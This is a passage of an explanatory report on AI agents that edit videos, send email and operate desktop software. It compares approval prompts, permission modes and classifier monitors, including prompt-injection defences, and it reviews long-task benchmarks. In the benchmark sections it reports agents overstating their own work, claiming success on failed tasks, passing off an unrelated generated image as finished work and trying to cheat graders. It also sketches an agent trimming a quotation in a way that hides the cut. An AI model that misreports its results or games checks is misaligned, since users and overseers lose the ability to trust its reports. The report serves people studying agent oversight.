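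The altered quotation is much harder to catch. If the agent ends the runner's sentence after "used", he recommends the app without his reservation about the map. With three cameras, the agent can switch to another angle at the cut so that the picture doesn't jump, which gives the developer less reason to suspect that anything is missing. Kinescope lists "hiding a jump cut" among the possible reasons for changing the shot. Human editors also shorten quotations misleadingly, but an editor who makes the cut by hand knows what came after it. An agent could give the developer the same knowledge by printing the full sentence from its transcript beside each shortened one.

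Gupta and colleagues' benchmark wasn't designed to find such errors. The video editors saw only the two finished videos they were comparing and a one-line description of the audience and purpose, so they couldn't have noticed a missing half-sentence. The researchers had also obtained releases and rights for the footage they commissioned, so those jobs didn't test whether an agent would notice a missing consent or licence.

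### A song for personal videos only

Adobe is testing an editing agent in Premiere Mobile, its editing app for phones. In November it added popular music to the app. No Film School's *Adobe MAX 2026* (2026) mentions hundreds of thousands of tracks, including music by Olivia Dean and Noah Kahan. According to Creative Bloq, the music licence covers only personal, non-commercial videos, but commercial projects can use Adobe's separate stock-audio library.

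The developer's video is an advertisement, so she can't use these songs in it. If the agent adds one anyway, she could watch the video repeatedly without noticing a problem, because the licence doesn't affect how the song sounds. Someone has to compare the licence with the video's purpose. The agent may have a record of where the song came from, but it may have no information that the video is commercial unless she has told it.

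The purpose of a video can also change after the edit. Suppose she first asks for a clip of a Sunday run to share with friends, and the agent adds one of the songs, as the licence allows. A month later she posts the same file on the app's account to attract customers, which the licence doesn't cover. A check during editing would have found nothing wrong, so someone has to check again when she publishes.

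AI-generated clips raise a similar problem. Adobe considers the output of its own Firefly models safe for commercial use, but it makes users responsible for deciding whether other companies' models suit their project. The assistant chooses the model unless the user names one. The user can look up that choice in the record of the assistant's steps but can't see it in the video. Someone who does the same work by hand may learn things along the way, such as which model she is about to use. Adobe overlooks this when it says that using the assistant is no less safe.

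### The decision to publish

Codex can take over the upload as well. In June OpenAI released Record & Replay for the Codex app on the Mac. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* gives the example of a YouTube upload with metadata, a thumbnail and subtitles. The user records the upload once, and Codex turns the recording into instructions that it can follow to repeat the task on its own. At launch the feature wasn't available in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

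Recording an upload captures the steps but not necessarily why the user thought the video was ready. The developer may have shown the runner the finished cut the evening before and asked whether he was happy with it. If she did that away from the computer, Codex has no record of it and can upload the next video without anyone having asked the runner.

Adobe plans to involve the user both before and after the agent's work. It has previewed agents that run continuously and handle recurring jobs. Engadget's *Adobe Firefly AI Assistant can now take on recurring tasks for you* describes a demonstration in which a user approved a plan for the assistant to organise footage as it arrived, apply colour presets, clean up the sound and make backups. International Business Times Australia's *Adobe Unveils Firefly AI Video Editor Upgrades at MAX 2026* (2026) reports that users will also be able to review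 the agents' work on a dashboard before approving it, and gives early 2027 for the first beta. A user can't catch an altered quotation when approving the plan, because the agent hasn't made the cut yet, but could catch it in the later review if the dashboard shows what the agent removed.

Correcting any of these mistakes before publication takes the developer some time. After publication, they affect other people. The runner appears to endorse an app he had reservations about, and footage of the man who didn't want to be filmed is online. She can take the video down, but some people will already have seen or copied it. OpenAI says its promotional video had more than 550,000 views in four days, so a correction on the fifth day would have come after all of those views.

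An instruction to edit a video therefore shouldn't count as permission to publish it. In the example, the developer asked for both at once, before there was a video to judge. The agent can still do nearly all the work, because YouTube lets users upload a video as private and make it public later. It could add the title, thumbnail and captions, then leave the visibility setting to her. Before she changes it, she should have the video, the runner's full sentences and the song's licence in front of her.

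## When products stop and ask the user

The developer in the last example kept one step for herself, changing the video from private to public. Companies can build a stop like this into a product so that users don't have to think of it. The company behind an agent decides which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it must refuse. Increasingly, the company also has a second model check what the agent is about to do. Most of what outsiders know about these rules comes from the companies' own documents and press reports about them. These sources describe what the companies intend, and an agent may not always behave that way.

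### One email through Claude Duet

On 21 October 2026 Anthropic opened a waiting list for Claude Duet, an agent for paying subscribers in the United States. Duet checks the user's connected accounts every few hours, points out what needs attention and does the work on its own cloud computer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) reports that Anthropic designed it mainly for business people and small companies.

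Suppose the developer of the running app asks Duet to email the runner his contract for appearing in her video. The contract PDF includes his bank details, and the same folder holds an earlier draft with a lower fee.

When Duet finds a file, writes a message and proposes to send it, the developer gets an approval card. The card shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. She can check that the address is the runner's and that the message reads well. But if the card gives only a file name for the attachment, she can't tell that Duet has picked the draft with the lower fee. Help Net Security doesn't mention whether she can open the file from the card.

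A separate automated check assesses whether the action matches what the user wanted. It runs outside the model that does the task, to protect it from prompt injection. If a web page told Duet to send every contract to a stranger, the check should find that the developer never asked for that. The page couldn't approve the card either, because the card is also outside the model. The check would probably miss the wrong draft, because the developer did ask Duet to send the runner a contract, and the check would have to identify which version she meant. Inc. Russia reports that the same classifier protects Claude Code.

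Another classifier checks outgoing messages for sensitive information. Anthropic tells Duet never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers, even if the user asks. Duet may share health information and other financial details with the user's explicit consent, and an instruction to send such information can count as consent.

It is unclear whether these checks would cover the runner's contract, because Help Net Security says that they apply to messages and browser uploads but doesn't mention email attachments. If the classifier reads the PDF, it may block a contract that the developer has good reason to send. If it doesn't read the file, the bank account number goes out despite the rule. After a block, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval, and the developer must notice what is missing. Anthropic acknowledges that the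 checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

Reports differ on whether Duet asks for approval before sending every email. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* says that Duet waits for approval before sending a message, paying for something, signing a document or deleting a file. Help Net Security mentions only "potentially sensitive" messages. It adds that payments and new accounts need approval each time, which suggests that users can approve some other actions in advance.

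Duet won't trade securities, move money between bank accounts or access someone else's account, even with approval. But it can run a payroll, according to Mynavi News, and a wrong salary could cost a small company a lot. For purchases, the payment service Link asks the user to approve the item and the amount, then pays with a virtual card to keep the real card number private.

At launch, users couldn't view Duet's browser. The developer could follow a task list and give instructions while Duet worked, but she wouldn't see the folder containing both versions of the contract. The card might be her only chance to notice the mistake before the email went out.

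### Claude Code's manual and automatic modes

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve any command that doesn't match a rule she has already set. According to Anthropic's documentation, suspicious commands need approval even if she has allowed them before. Complex commands come with an explanation in plain language. This helps people who can't read the command, but they have to trust that the explanation is complete.

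Anthropic's chat applications have a simpler version of the same idea. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user could let Claude read her calendar without asking, but require her approval before it changes anything there.

In Claude Code's auto mode, classifiers approve actions in place of the user. One layer of defence checks what Claude reads and another checks what it does. Anthropic describes the mode as a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. The classifiers are meant to stop dangerous actions that the user didn't intend and let everything else run without a prompt. Anthropic cites several past errors, including one in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared software project.

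A classifier that looks for danger is unlikely to stop a safe command that does the wrong thing. If the developer asks Claude Code to put the new logo in her app and it uses last year's, the command doesn't look dangerous. She might have caught the mistake in Manual mode if she had recognised the file name in the prompt.

The company Unless writes on its blog that Anthropic has announced auto mode will become the default. It cites a trial in which the automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. Unless argues that approving each action isn't oversight, because people learn to approve requests just to get through them. It would rather have someone set a boundary in advance and have the system enforce it.

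Anthropic also relies on boundaries that limit what an agent can access. *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A permission prompt or a classifier helps only if the person or the classifier catches the bad action. An agent without a password for the live customer database can't erase the data even if both make a mistake.

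### Approval and automated review in ChatGPT and Codex

Codex's default rules depend largely on where an action takes place. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, describes three modes for Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app:

- In "Ask for approval", the agent can edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands. It asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond the workspace. OpenAI recommends starting with this mode for most tasks.
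- In "Auto-review", a separate agent handles the requests to go further.
- "Full access" is the least restricted mode.

Users have to enable the second and third modes in the settings before they can choose them.

Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to the rest of the computer, and asks for permission before doing anything outside it. OpenAI uses a separate agent to review these requests because the main agent is trying to finish the task and so may judge its own requests too generously. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI also wants to avoid constant interruptions, since a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask the user for permission to open a web page.

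But the reviewer only receives requests to leave the sandbox. If Codex overwrites the only copy of the app's German text inside the workspace, no request reaches the reviewer. The developer wouldn't get a prompt in "Ask for approval" mode either, because Codex is allowed to edit workspace files without approval.

OpenAI also has rules that depend on what an action does. ChatGPT Work, in which the model writes code and operates business applications, has confirmation policies like those in Codex. These can require approval before what OpenAI calls "consequential actions". Both products can also review tool calls automatically. In OpenAI's own tests, these measures reduced unintended outcomes. Company administrators can restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop applications and control uploads and downloads.

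The person who sets these rules may not be the one who uses the agent. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that organisations set up in ChatGPT need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but the agent's author can alter this. If the author turns approval off for an agent that emails customers, a colleague who runs it later may not realise that it used to need approval. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that users' own settings don't override their workspace's policies.

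ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browser agent, stops for a different reason. When it reaches a login page, it needs the user's password, so it pauses and asks her to take control of its browser. OpenAI recommends typing passwords there instead of in the chat. The user sees the page at that moment, so she could notice that it belongs to the wrong service. But if she is already signed in to a shop, the same pause wouldn't happen before the agent orders something.

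GPT-6 Astra has an extra layer of monitoring, in which classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop any that may be unauthorised. OpenAI says that people using ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. In products that developers build on the API, the task stops, and the developers have to decide how to tell the user and whether the task can start again.

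### Questions during the work

An agent asks for approval after it has chosen an action, but sometimes it first needs a fact that only the user has. In Codex, Astra can ask for that fact and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, Astra proceeds on reasonable assumptions where it judges this appropriate, but it waits for a reply before making decisions with serious consequences.

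Suppose the developer tells Codex to get her app ready for the store, then goes to lunch. Codex can't tell whether the map should show each run to everyone or only to friends. It sends her the question and works on the screenshots. After half an hour without an answer, it assumes that only friends should see the runs and writes the description on that basis. It should still wait for her before it submits the app.

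This avoids wasting the developer's lunch hour, and she can easily correct the description if the assumption was wrong. But Codex may treat a decision as minor when it isn't. The same assumption about the map could affect an answer in the privacy form or the age rating. By the time Codex asks to submit the app, the developer may have forgotten the question or think Codex found the answer in her code. It would help her if the final request listed every assumption and where Codex had used it.

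Both companies also publish general principles for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that waiting for a person can slow down long tasks. It tells Claude to find ways to ask questions while it keeps working, and to make its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec requires agents to work within a scope agreed with the user, which should cover acceptable side effects and when the agent should check in.

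These principles guide the model's judgment, whereas the harness can enforce an approval prompt regardless of that judgment. If Claude wrongly judges a deletion to be reversible, the constitution gives it less reason to stop, but a harness that requires approval for every deletion would still stop it.

### Dots and work without a user present

OpenAI's dots often work while nobody is watching. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes built-in rules for taking action, Custom Rules for the user's preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Bonifacic's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) reports that the user can also open a dot's computer, which Duet didn't offer at launch.

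A custom rule can fit a user's situation better than a general one. The developer might want her dot to ask before it emails anyone outside her company, since a careless message to a customer would do more harm than one to a colleague. But she has to think of each risk in advance, and this rule wouldn't apply if her dot sent a colleague the contract with the runner's bank details.

When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through connected apps for ways to help. During this background research it can't send messages, change anything in the apps or control its browser or computer, according to *OpenAI's Dots explained* in The Indian Express. This simple limit lets the dot run unattended without asking the user anything, and a misunderstanding can't change her files. The dot can still misread what it finds. If it takes the lower fee from the old contract and later suggests paying the runner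 that amount, the mistake still reaches the developer despite the read-only limit.

Duet instead applies its ordinary approval rules to background routines. It can therefore prepare more of the work alone, but several approval requests may be waiting when the user returns.

### Rules for five kinds of action

Some approval rules apply only to one application or one group of customers. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that when Claude manages a Gmail inbox, it asks by default before sending an email. Users can turn this off, after which Claude writes and sends emails without showing them to the user. In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude for Small Business, a set of connectors and ready-made workflows. According to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Anthropic Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the user approves before Claude sends, posts or pays for anything.

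In the table, "not stated" means the source in the last column gives no specific rule for that action, though the product may still have one.

| Product | Sending | Paying | Deleting | Publishing | Creating accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Duet | Asks, at least if the message may be sensitive | Asks every time | Asks | Not stated | Asks every time | Help Net Security |
| Claude in Gmail | Asks, unless the user turns this off | Doesn't apply | Can move email to the trash but can't delete it permanently | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Engadget |
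| Claude for Small Business | Asks | Asks | Not stated | Asks | Not stated | Releasebot |
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Asks by default | Not stated | Asks by default | Asks by default | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Dots, background research only | Can't | Not stated | Can't delete in apps | Can't publish through apps | Can't use the browser to do it | The Indian Express |
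| Meta's Muse | Asks before sending email | Asks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mynavi News |

The row for workspace agents is partly interpretation. OpenAI refers to actions that can write to an application, which would normally include sending, deleting and publishing. For ChatGPT Work and Codex, its announcement says only that users may have to approve "consequential actions", which could include all five.

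The rules for publishing are the least clear, although publishing was the step that mattered most for both the app and the video. A YouTube upload could count as sending a file, changing an account or making a post. Duet's checks cover browser uploads, but they look for sensitive information, so they wouldn't catch a misleadingly shortened quotation in an advertisement. A user who wants to be asked before anything becomes public should say so in her instructions, even if the product already asks before it sends messages.

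### Where to put the review point

Products also differ in how they present work for approval. The developer now has contracts for twelve runners from the group run, and she wants an agent to email each runner the right one.

She could approve a plan first. Anthropic added this option to Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), once the user approves a plan, Claude carries out the whole workflow within it and doesn't ask again until it has finished. The plan might say that the agent will match each contract to a name and send it. She could notice that the plan includes a runner who has dropped out. But the plan, like the one in Adobe's demonstration, comes before the work, so it can't show that two runners are called Anna and that the agent will mix up their contracts.

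With step-by-step approval, she sees each recipient and message, and could catch the mix-up if the card shows enough of the contract. But she also has to answer twelve similar requests, and by the tenth she may be approving them without reading. Anthropic limited Duet's requests for this reason, saying that too many "teach people to tap through them". Asking less often should help her read each request more carefully, but the agent has to pick the right actions to ask about.

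A pause button lets her stop the agent at any time. It is most useful when something visibly goes wrong, for example if the agent opens her private photos instead of the contracts. Even then, the agent could send several emails before she reacts. An agent can also pause itself if it notices two Annas and recognises that this matters.

The agent could leave all twelve emails as drafts. She could then correct the text, open the attachments and send each message when she is ready. In June 2026 Anthropic made this kind of editing easier in Claude by letting users highlight part of a draft and type the change they want beside the chat. Reviewing drafts works well for catching errors in the text but less well for catching missing facts. If one runner has emailed to say that he has changed banks, his contract looks correct unless she also sees that email. Permissions also have to enforce the limit.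 Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 can both draft and send email, so unless sending needs approval or an administrator has blocked it, she is relying on the agent to follow an instruction to stop at drafts.

Finally, she could review the whole batch in a table with each runner's name, address, fee and file. This makes some errors much easier to find, such as the same file beside both Annas' names, which she wouldn't notice by reading either email on its own. But a table leaves out most of each contract, and one wrong fee among twelve is easy to overlook. Clicking "send all" would then send every mistake she missed at the same time.

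For these contracts, she would do best to combine a batch table with drafts. She could check the table for mismatched names and files, then open the contracts for the two Annas and anyone whose details have changed. The agent would still do the searching, matching and writing, while she spent her time on the few emails most likely to be wrong.

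## Benchmarks of long tasks in desktop software

The more often an agent makes mistakes, the more of its work the developer needs to check. Most figures on how often agents make mistakes come from benchmarks, in which researchers give different agents the same tasks and score them the same way. Early desktop benchmarks mostly used tasks that take a person a few minutes, but some newer ones use tasks that take hours.

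### From a prepared desktop to a score

Cua-Bench, which Bonacci and colleagues built, follows the usual method. Each task has three parts:

1. A setup script puts a computer in a known state, for example with certain files and applications open.
2. The agent receives the instruction and works until it stops or uses up its allowance of steps.
3. An evaluator, usually another script, inspects the saved files and the state of the applications and calculates a score.

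Nobody watches or corrects the agent in the second part, so the score measures its performance without supervision, though on a computer where mistakes do no harm.

In July the team reported results for 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards. The evaluator exports a list of the components and connections in the saved design and compares it with a reference. Seven models had up to 200 steps per task. GPT-5.5 completed the most, 6 of 25. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 5 but had the highest average score, because it earned partial credit on three others. Each task is worth four percentage points, so the difference between the two models means little.

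The agents fully succeeded only when editing an existing design, and all seven models scored zero on tasks that began with an empty page. The models often made sensible changes but then ran out of steps, which a demonstration of one successful run wouldn't show.

### OSWorld 2.0

Yuan and colleagues' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 tasks from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Agents already do well on the original tasks. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on a revised version of them, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

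In one long task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, compare them with bank charges and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive that changes what the employee can claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before it submits anything.

The researchers host their own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so every agent starts from the same state. They can send messages while the agent works. In some tasks, a language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

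Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. A small share came from interviews with people who do the work for a living. Two people then completed each task to confirm it was possible, and the team ran agents on the tasks to find loopholes. For example, if a task requires the shortest walking route but the evaluator checks only the stops, an agent could earn credit for a driving route.

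At the end of a run, the evaluator checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Scripts handle most of them, for example by testing whether a field contains the right amount. AI models judge the checkpoints that are harder to script, such as whether an email suits its context, and these checkpoints account for 11.53% of the total score.

In the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full within 500 steps, at a cost of about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

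The agents could usually click the right button or write working code. They failed more often because they lost track of a requirement, missed a message, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. Different models made different mistakes on the same task. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in a spreadsheet, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. A reviewer who had learned to look for one model's mistakes could miss the other's.

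### Binary and partial scores

A binary score counts only fully completed tasks, while a partial score gives credit for each part done. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new software on their own, gives the formulas. If there are N tasks and each has a score s between 0 and 1, then:

- partial score = 100 × (sum of all the scores s) / N
- binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

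Suppose the developer asks an agent to file an expense claim for filming her video. The evaluator has 20 checkpoints of equal weight, and the agent passes 19. It enters every amount and attaches every receipt but gives an old bank account for the repayment, so its partial score is 95% and its binary score is zero.

Suppose two agents are each asked to file ten such claims. The first gives the old account every time, so it has a partial score of 95% and a binary score of 0%. The second files six perfect claims and doesn't start the other four, so both its scores are 60%. If nobody checks the claims, the second agent is clearly better, because the first sends all the money to the wrong account. But the first saves more work if someone always checks the account number.

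OpenAI reports only partial scores for its models on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, with about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, with about 75 minutes. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, not its binary score of 20.6%. Astra's partial score doesn't determine its binary score, which could in principle be anything from zero to 72.6%.

The partial and binary scores can rank runs differently. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a research partner in the project, one run of Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 73.11% and a binary score of 33.33%. Another run with less reasoning effort has a lower partial score, 68.92%, but a higher binary score, 36.89%.

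Public trackers differ in which score they put first. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the binary score. Steel, a software vendor with its own leaderboard, ranks models by partial score because that score separates them better. The table gives some of the results available by late November.

| Model | Task set | Binary | Partial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108 tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
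| Claude Opus 5, highest entry | OSWorld 2.0, release not stated | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry at the same effort | OSWorld 2.0, release not stated | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset | Not given | 65.7% | OpenAI |
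| Gemini 4 Argon | Offline subset, best of three runs | Not given | 69.2% | Steel |

The best binary score has therefore roughly doubled since June, though the exact increase is uncertain. Snorkel AI doesn't explain why its two entries for Opus 5 differ by 13 points. The researchers changed some tasks and their grading in August, which could partly explain the difference.

The offline subset consists of the tasks that work without internet access, 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent*. It doesn't seem much easier than the full benchmark. Steel lists a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the full benchmark, from an earlier launch, which is three points below its score on the subset. Opus 5 scored 70.6% on the full benchmark according to Anthropic, and 70.2% on the subset according to OpenAI.

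Agents in these comparisons may also have different tools. In the June paper, agents received screenshots and mostly worked through the screen, although they could also use a terminal. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system with a dedicated role for running shell commands, which can read files and process long texts directly. The same model could score higher with that system without being better at using a screen.

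OpenAI's times come from simulations of how long the model takes to respond. Astra's time of 40 minutes is less than half the human time of 1.6 hours, but it includes tasks that Astra left incomplete, while the human time is for finished work on the full set. If the developer has to spend half an hour finding and fixing the wrong bank account, she loses more than half the time the agent saved.

### Professional tools and changing instructions

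In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agents on 538 tasks in programs such as Blender, for 3D work, and Kdenlive, for video editing. They scored each task as pass or fail, with no partial credit. On 386 standard tasks, where the instruction stays the same, Kimi-K2.6 did best, completing 33.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 31.6%.

Completion rates dropped steeply on longer tasks, which the averages don't show. Both models completed about 41% of the tasks that combine a few dependent operations. On the hardest level, based on real professional workflows, Kimi-K2.6 completed 21.6% and GPT-5.4 completed 9.5%.

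In the other 152 tasks, a simulated user sends further messages. This user may interrupt after a fixed number of steps, answer a question from the agent, or ask for changes once the agent says it has finished. GPT-5.4 did best, with 27.6%. Both leading models handled specific corrections well, which suggests that reviewing a draft and asking for changes can work. They did worst when they needed to ask for missing information. They usually guessed and continued, even though they could ask.

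Wang and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, so their results are not evidence for or against OpenAI's claim that Astra asks about facts that could change the outcome. Their simulated user also follows a script, while a real user might be away from the computer or answer a question with another question.

One video-editing task in OSWorld 2.0 shows why it matters what the evaluator inspects. The agent had to recreate an edit as a project with a timeline, but GPT-5.5 concentrated on making a video that resembled the target and lost the timeline structure. Someone who watched only the video might not have noticed the problem until they tried to move a clip. Neither OSWorld 2.0 nor DeskCraft is mainly about video, and Gupta and colleagues' tests with raw footage provide more evidence about editing quality.

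### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects come from 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for nearly acceptable results.

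*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 of 240 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. AI companies have released newer models since, so the current best rate may be higher.

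Better models probably explain only part of the increase. The Center also gave the new agents a better setup, with up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. Users could arrange the same kind of review, so the gain is still relevant to them.

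One project was a 60-second animated advertisement based on a recorded voiceover, similar to the developer's video. Newer models produced smoother animation, but the Center says a client wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's version as finished work.

### How errors add up over a long run

Long tasks are hard partly because a single mistake can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it can't repair errors, its chance of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, that chance is about 61% over 50 steps and about 13% over 200.

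*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the model Qwen-CUA-Max completed 21.2% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, taking an average of 207 steps per task. If the simple formula applied, each step would be about 99.3% reliable. To complete 90% of tasks of that length, the model would need about 99.95% reliability per step, or one uncorrected error in 2,000 steps.

Real agents can repair some errors. If an agent makes mistakes in 1% of steps but notices and fixes half of them, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake. The table shows the chance of a correct result under different assumptions.

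| Errors per step | Share the agent repairs | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 61% | 13% |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 37% |
| 1% | Four in five | 90% | 67% |
| 0.1% | None | 95% | 82% |

On a 200-step task, an agent that repairs four in five of its mistakes does five times as well as one that repairs none. But an agent can't repair an email it has already sent, and a repair can introduce another error. Yuan and colleagues found that recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the activity of the agents they examined. This figure measures effort rather than the share of errors fixed. A nearly perfect agent would also spend little time on repairs, but these agents failed most tasks, so they probably missed many errors they could have fixed.

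Errors also tend to come in groups, which the formula ignores. If an agent misunderstands the instruction in one run out of ten and gets 10% of the steps in that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine, its average reliability per step is 99%. About 90% of its 50-step runs are then correct, instead of the 61% the formula gives, and the runs with a misunderstanding contain about five errors each.

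This helps the agent's score but makes some kinds of checking less useful. If the agent has misunderstood which bank account to use, it may compare the form with its mistaken belief and find no problem. Running the task again may produce the same error. Wang and colleagues had Kimi-K2.6 repeat a selection of standard tasks. It completed 28.7% with one attempt each, and 45.6% at least once in six attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 87%. Many of the failures therefore came from tasks that the agent couldn't do.

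On other tasks the agent succeeded only some of the time. The share of tasks it completed in every attempt fell as the researchers added attempts. An agent that filed last month's claim correctly may therefore file this month's incorrectly.

The number of steps an agent takes also differs from the time a person needs. On the Remote Labor Index, agents didn't do worse on projects that had taken the professional longer. The Center explains that current models can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but fail at music transcription that a skilled person does quickly. In OSWorld 2.0, longer tasks were harder overall, but 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also hard for agents, so a user can't tell how risky a task is from how long it would have taken her.

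### When the agent says it has finished

At the end of a run, the agent usually tells the user whether it succeeded, but the benchmarks score the result regardless of the agent's report. In DeskCraft, for example, an agent can end a run by signalling that it is done, and the evaluator then checks separately whether the task is complete.

For a user who was away during the run, the accuracy of the agent's report matters almost as much as the score. Two agents that each complete 60 of 100 tasks get the same binary score, even if one reports 100 successes and the other correctly identifies the 40 failures. The second agent's user knows which tasks need her attention, while the first agent's user has to check all 100 or accept 40 bad results.

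Evidence suggests that many agents are closer to the first kind. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index tended to overrate their own work, like the video-editing agents that claimed success for nearly all their failed edits. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed model and an attractive picture from an image generator. The client would have had to open the model to discover that the picture wasn't made from it.

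In OpenAI's own test of a related problem, Astra made misleading claims about its abilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't measure how often agents falsely report finishing a task, since an agent can describe its abilities accurately and still be wrong about whether it finished.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The paper concludes that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 22%. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its answer. In another seven, the task itself was broken, including one that required the agent to show the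 battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The error rate was 17.5% for the older, shorter OSWorld tasks. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking that benchmark before release and still collected about 300 reports of problems afterwards.

When checkers wrongly reject successful work, agents look worse than they are. If an agent scores 50% on a benchmark, and 10.7% of its recorded failures were really successes, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, its true success rate would be about five points higher. But the researchers didn't examine any runs scored as successes, so they can't say how many of those were wrong. False passes would make the true rate lower, and they are more dangerous for users because they would hide bad work.

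Bonacci and colleagues check each task's evaluator for false passes before they publish the task. They have one agent do the task properly and another try to earn the points while deliberately violating its requirements. The evaluator must give the first full credit and penalise the second. This catches cheats that the second agent tries, though others may remain.

An AI judge can pass many projects that people would reject. The Center built one that opened the agent's and the professional's work in real applications. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The Center says this happens because judging the work requires the same software skills that the agents lack. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right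 order, so it could help someone choose between two agents, but it would be unreliable for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

### What a high score says about leaving an agent alone

For an unattended run, the binary score is the better guide because it counts only results that need no further work. Even when that score is high, a user may still have a lot to check. If an agent completes 90% of tasks and the developer gives it ten, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%, assuming failures are independent. The evaluator can find the failures because it has the correct answers, which the developer usually lacks. Working them out for every task would be about as much work as doing the job herself.

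A partial score is more useful when a person will finish the work, but it doesn't measure how long that will take. The agent might miss the checkpoint for a file name or the one for the bank account, and a partial score may weight both equally.

Both scores also leave out anything the evaluator doesn't inspect. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that published a software project as instructed but exposed a secret key in one of its files, and they report such side effects separately from the score. The test environment also removes the consequences of mistakes. If an agent submits a false expense claim in a test, researchers can reset the virtual machine, but a real user would have to explain the claim to her employer.

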